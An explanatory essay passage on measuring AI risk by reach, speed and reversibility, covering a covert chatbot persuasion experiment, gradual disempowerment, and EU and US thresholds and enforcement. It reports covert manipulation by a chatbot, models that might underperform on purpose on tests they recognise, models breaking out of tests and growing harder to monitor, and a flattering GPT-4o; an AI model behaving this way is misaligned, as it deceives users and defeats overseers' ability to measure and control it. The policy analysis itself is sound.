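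Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's version, but 40% still never saw a mention. Even among people who did see the arguments, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably much easier to ignore than a debate.

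If a company tried this on 100 million people and got the same 1-point result, it would gain a net one million supporters. In a yes-or-no vote, a million people switching sides changes the margin by two million votes, which could easily decide a close election. But the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the company might lose as many as 1.6 million supporters or gain as many as 3.7 million. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

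The figure of one million also depends on the chatbot arguing against each user's existing view, as it did in the experiment. A company promoting one side would gain little from users who already agreed with it. To win over a million people openly, it would need persuasive conversations with only about 4.8 million, less than 5% of its users. Getting them to have those conversations would be harder, since about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

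Velez and colleagues probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice, because they paid people to keep chatting and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions. But they also kept their chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company might do. Even so, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

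### Can slow change still be dangerous?

Gradual effects leave people more time to respond, but asbestos and carbon dioxide show that they may not use it. A technology can also do harm without failing or being misused, as the tomato harvester did. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls this structural risk, because the danger comes from the situation in which people make decisions. Some historians think railways helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI might have a similar effect if it got so good at finding hidden missiles and submarines that a government felt it had to fire its own missiles first or lose them.

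This kind of pressure can contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. Many people blamed the vision system instead. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. Replacing one engineer might have changed little if the next had faced the same pressure.

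The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to the largest risks. She calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a sudden loss of control over a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive each harm alone, but together they could weaken it until a shock it would once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. For example, a long power cut does more damage if people no longer believe official instructions and hospitals have stopped paying for generators.

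In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why the harms Kasirzadeh describes might accumulate faster than people repair them, even if no AI has hostile aims. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens, and AI could put every government in that position. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to rivals that did not, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to restrain them.

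Suppose that each year AI takes over 3% of the work people still do. People would do 54% of the original work after 20 years and 22% after 50, though no single year would look like a turning point.

Critics reply that the amount of work to be done has never been fixed. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, but the farmers' descendants kept their influence because they found other jobs. This is a good answer as long as people can do the new jobs better or more cheaply than AI. Critics also say that people who own reliable AI systems could use them to spot the danger and defend their interests, and would still have votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since anyone who acted alone on such a warning would lose out to competitors.

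The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that organisations can run entirely without people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need many people, although perhaps not enough to give ordinary citizens much influence.

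Gradual disempowerment is easier to look for than a sudden takeover. Statisticians can track wages as a share of national income and the share of taxes that comes from workers, and auditors can count how often officials overrule automated decisions. The rising wages and employment that Kapoor and Narayanan cite are evidence against the process being far advanced, but they are little guide to what would happen if AI became able to do most new jobs too.

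A slow loss of control could also weaken the institutions that resilience depends on. arXiv was able to change its rules in October because people there still read the papers and saw what was happening. If it handed moderation to AI and its volunteers gradually left, it might handle far more papers, but nobody there could tell whether it was judging them well.

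## How do laws measure reach, speed and reversibility?

A law on AI has to specify which companies have duties and when those duties begin. Statistics on gradual change, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, are too indirect for this. Legislators have mostly used quantities that companies and regulators can measure, such as computing power, users, deaths or dollars. The European Union (EU) has also tried to describe reach, speed and reversibility in words.

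### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the Act bans some practices and sets requirements for systems in listed fields. Sorting by use works badly for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write advertisements and another to screen job applicants. Legislators therefore created a separate category for such models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

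Within that category, the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

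Reach is therefore one of two ways to show a significant impact, and the definition includes neither speed nor reversibility. Irreversibility does appear in Article 3's definition of a "serious incident", under which a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. A three-day blackout that engineers fully repaired might not qualify as such a disruption, though any deaths it caused would qualify under another part of the definition.

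### A threshold of 10^25 operations

A company cannot easily tell whether its model fits this definition, so the Act sets a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days.

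Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Increasing the weights to 120 billion raises the total to about 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

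A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold, but had not done so by 27 July 2026, when the Act was last amended.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Five concern the model itself, including its size, training data and test results, and two concern its users. The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also considers the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no figure for them.

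The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is less than one in 3,000. The count is also a crude measure of reach, because a bank with ten million customers and a freelance translator each count once. People who download a model and run it on their own computers don't have to register, so a popular downloadable model might have very few registered users.

### What computing power leaves out

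The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes computing power as one of several "approximations" for capability. Legislators expected the threshold to need adjusting as methods and chips improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold.

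DeepSeek's R1 shows both weaknesses of the measure, since computing power understated the model's ability and did not indicate its reach. The company reported that it trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that each token passed through about 37 billion of the model's weights. By the engineers' formula, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

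Some risks depend much more on reach than on ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure reach. One of its examples is bias, which can become a systemic risk once a model is widely used, however capable it is. A model that slightly underrates women's job applications can do harm without advanced ability if thousands of employers use it.

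The Act is unclear about whether a mediocre but very popular model poses systemic risk. Article 3 ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the recital treats reach as a separate ground. Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to theirs, so the Commission could probably include a popular one. The model's provider could reply that recitals cannot override the definition, and no court has yet settled the question.

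Another study in the research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several tests, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, into one measure of capability, which regulators would compare with a reference model's score. This would catch an efficient model like R1, but it still would not measure reach, and a model that recognised the tests might do badly on purpose.

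### Six characteristics in the Code of Practice

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to the properties that researchers of technological risk use. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 1,400 participants.

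Appendix 1.2 of the code repeats the three parts of the legal definition as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk and adds six "contributing characteristics". The table applies these to a large-scale cyber attack carried out using an AI model, and to a chatbot that gives one person the wrong dose of a medicine.

| Contributing characteristic | Large-scale cyber attack | One wrong answer about a dose |
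|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's abilities | Yes, because better models find and exploit more flaws | Hardly, since weak models also make this mistake |
| Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach | Partly, because more users may include more attackers | No for this answer, yes for the flaw behind it |
| High velocity: harm may outpace the response | Yes, malicious software can spread in minutes | The answer is instant, but the harm does not spread |
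| Compounding or cascading: the risk can set off others | Yes, a power cut can stop hospitals and payments | No |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Mixed: backups restore files, not lives | From trivial to permanent, if the person dies |
| Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can do great harm | Yes, a small team can disrupt thousands of organisations | No, it affects one user |

The cyber attack has most of the six characteristics and can meet all three essential conditions. Cyber offence is also one of four risks that every company following the code's safety chapter must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

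A single answer that gives a wrong dose does not meet the essential conditions, even if it kills somebody, because older models make the same error and one answer has no significant effect on the EU market. But if a model gave a dangerous dose once in ten million conversations, and people had a billion conversations with it every day, it would give 100 dangerous answers a day. The total could matter a great deal, yet a company could still argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

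The code's description of velocity is good because it compares the harm's speed with the time needed to respond. Its description of reversibility combines how long a change persists with whether people can undo it, which Klinke and Renn kept separate. The larger weakness is that none of the six characteristics has a numerical threshold, so a company can describe the same risk as fast or slow without breaking any rule. The code also does not specify how many characteristics a risk needs or how to weigh them.

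Numbers for speed appear only in the deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

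The deadlines depend more on reach and reversibility than on intensity, since a company has five times as long to report a death as to report a permanent failure of infrastructure. This makes some sense, because a failing power grid can endanger many more people while officials wait. But the deadline is counted only from when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, so even a two-day deadline would have allowed more than six months to pass without a report. Such reports mainly help people prevent later incidents, since they would come too late to stop a worm like Slammer, which infected most of its targets in ten minutes.

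### Counting users, deaths and dollars

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, measures reach by counting users. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission put ChatGPT in this class as a search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that its search function had 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give outsiders access to data. The company had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

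However, Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not its conversational part. Someone who asks about a medicine may be covered if ChatGPT searches the web, but not if it answers from what it learned in training. A count of users also doesn't measure intensity, since a person looking for a recipe and a person in despair each count as one user.

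California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for both training computation and harm. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

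The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack that people direct closely with a model's help may therefore fall outside the California definition, although it is central to the cyber risk in the EU code.

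New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments made the law closely match California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. California's deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

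SB 53 applies only to AI, but older disasters show what its test of harm would catch.

| Event | Harm | Would it pass the test of size? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes, if lost data and business count as property damage |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million in 45 minutes | No |
| Two Comet crashes, 1954 | 56 deaths, 35 in one crash and 21 in the other | No, because neither crash killed more than 50 |
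| Asbestos in Britain, 2020s | More than 2,000 deaths a year from mesothelioma | No, because there was no single incident |

The Comets broke up because of the same design weakness, so a test that added up the harm from one cause would have covered them. The law leaves open whether a fault in an AI model that killed one person in each of 60 hospitals would be one incident or 60. Neither asbestos nor the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh described would qualify on either reading, because no single event causes the harm. A fixed number of deaths also doesn't measure whether recovery is possible, so 40 deaths in a disaster that permanently poisoned a river would count for less than 60 in an explosion, unless the property damage passed $1 billion.

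### Should the law use simple numbers?

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues that the EU's concept of systemic risk makes uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. He objects that the law defines high-impact capabilities by what the best models can already do, so the standard moves as new models are released. The computing threshold has the opposite problem because it stays fixed while methods change. He adds that a model below the threshold could cause systemic harm if it were installed in critical infrastructure, while one above it might cause none.

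Carey also objects that the companies creating the risk help define it, and he expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure over harm to democracy or fundamental rights. The final code partly supports his objection, because it lists fundamental rights only among the broader types of risk to consider and lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But Carey was writing about drafts. The final version gives companies less freedom than he feared, because it specifies four risks that every signatory must assess and generally requires evaluations by independent outsiders.

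His third objection bears most directly on reach. The Act puts heavy duties on the most powerful models but few on ordinary products built with them, although people encounter AI through products. A company that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model mainly has to disclose its use of AI, unless the product is classed as high-risk. Some duties for high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that certain users of these systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027.

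One argument for simple numbers is that companies can apply them in advance. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, whereas, according to the recital, people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. A number is also easy to check and hard to dispute, and it spares small companies from the rules. Carey cites an estimate that only about 25 models had crossed 10^25 operations by 2025. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that computing power works best as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

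This is a good defence of the computing threshold for risks from advanced abilities, such as help with biological weapons. If the filter wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork and can ask for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model could do far more harm, so it makes sense to set the threshold low. The defence does not work for risks from wide use, because no computing threshold can separate a model with a thousand users from one with a hundred million. A second filter based on the number of users would be nearly as simple, but it would need to count the people a model affects through other companies' products.

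Nobody can count the victims of a disaster before it happens, so a threshold of deaths or damage, such as 50 victims, defines which scenarios a company should plan for rather than whether the law covers the company. It is reasonable to make companies plan for sudden disasters, but slow or scattered harm then needs other rules, such as liability for individual injuries.

### Enforcement in December 2026

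The EU's AI Office gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

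Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models during tests. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about evidence that new models are harder to monitor.

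By 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission had opened no formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

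It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release, and the harm in these cases spread over the internet rather than through a chain of customers. The Commission could instead argue that the companies had failed to assess risks in their internal research. The exclusion is based on the assumption that a model affects nobody outside the company until it goes on sale, but the break-ins showed that this is false.

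In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories called for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of $20 billion would be $600 million.

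Removing a model from the market cannot recall its published weights, yet the code sets no limit on publishing them. It lists a company's release strategy only as a possible source of risk, and a company's commitment to protect a model's weights from theft ends once it publishes them. A regulator could measure reversibility as the number of hours a company would need to withdraw a model from every user. Withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o took about a day, but a company cannot withdraw a model from every user after publishing its weights.
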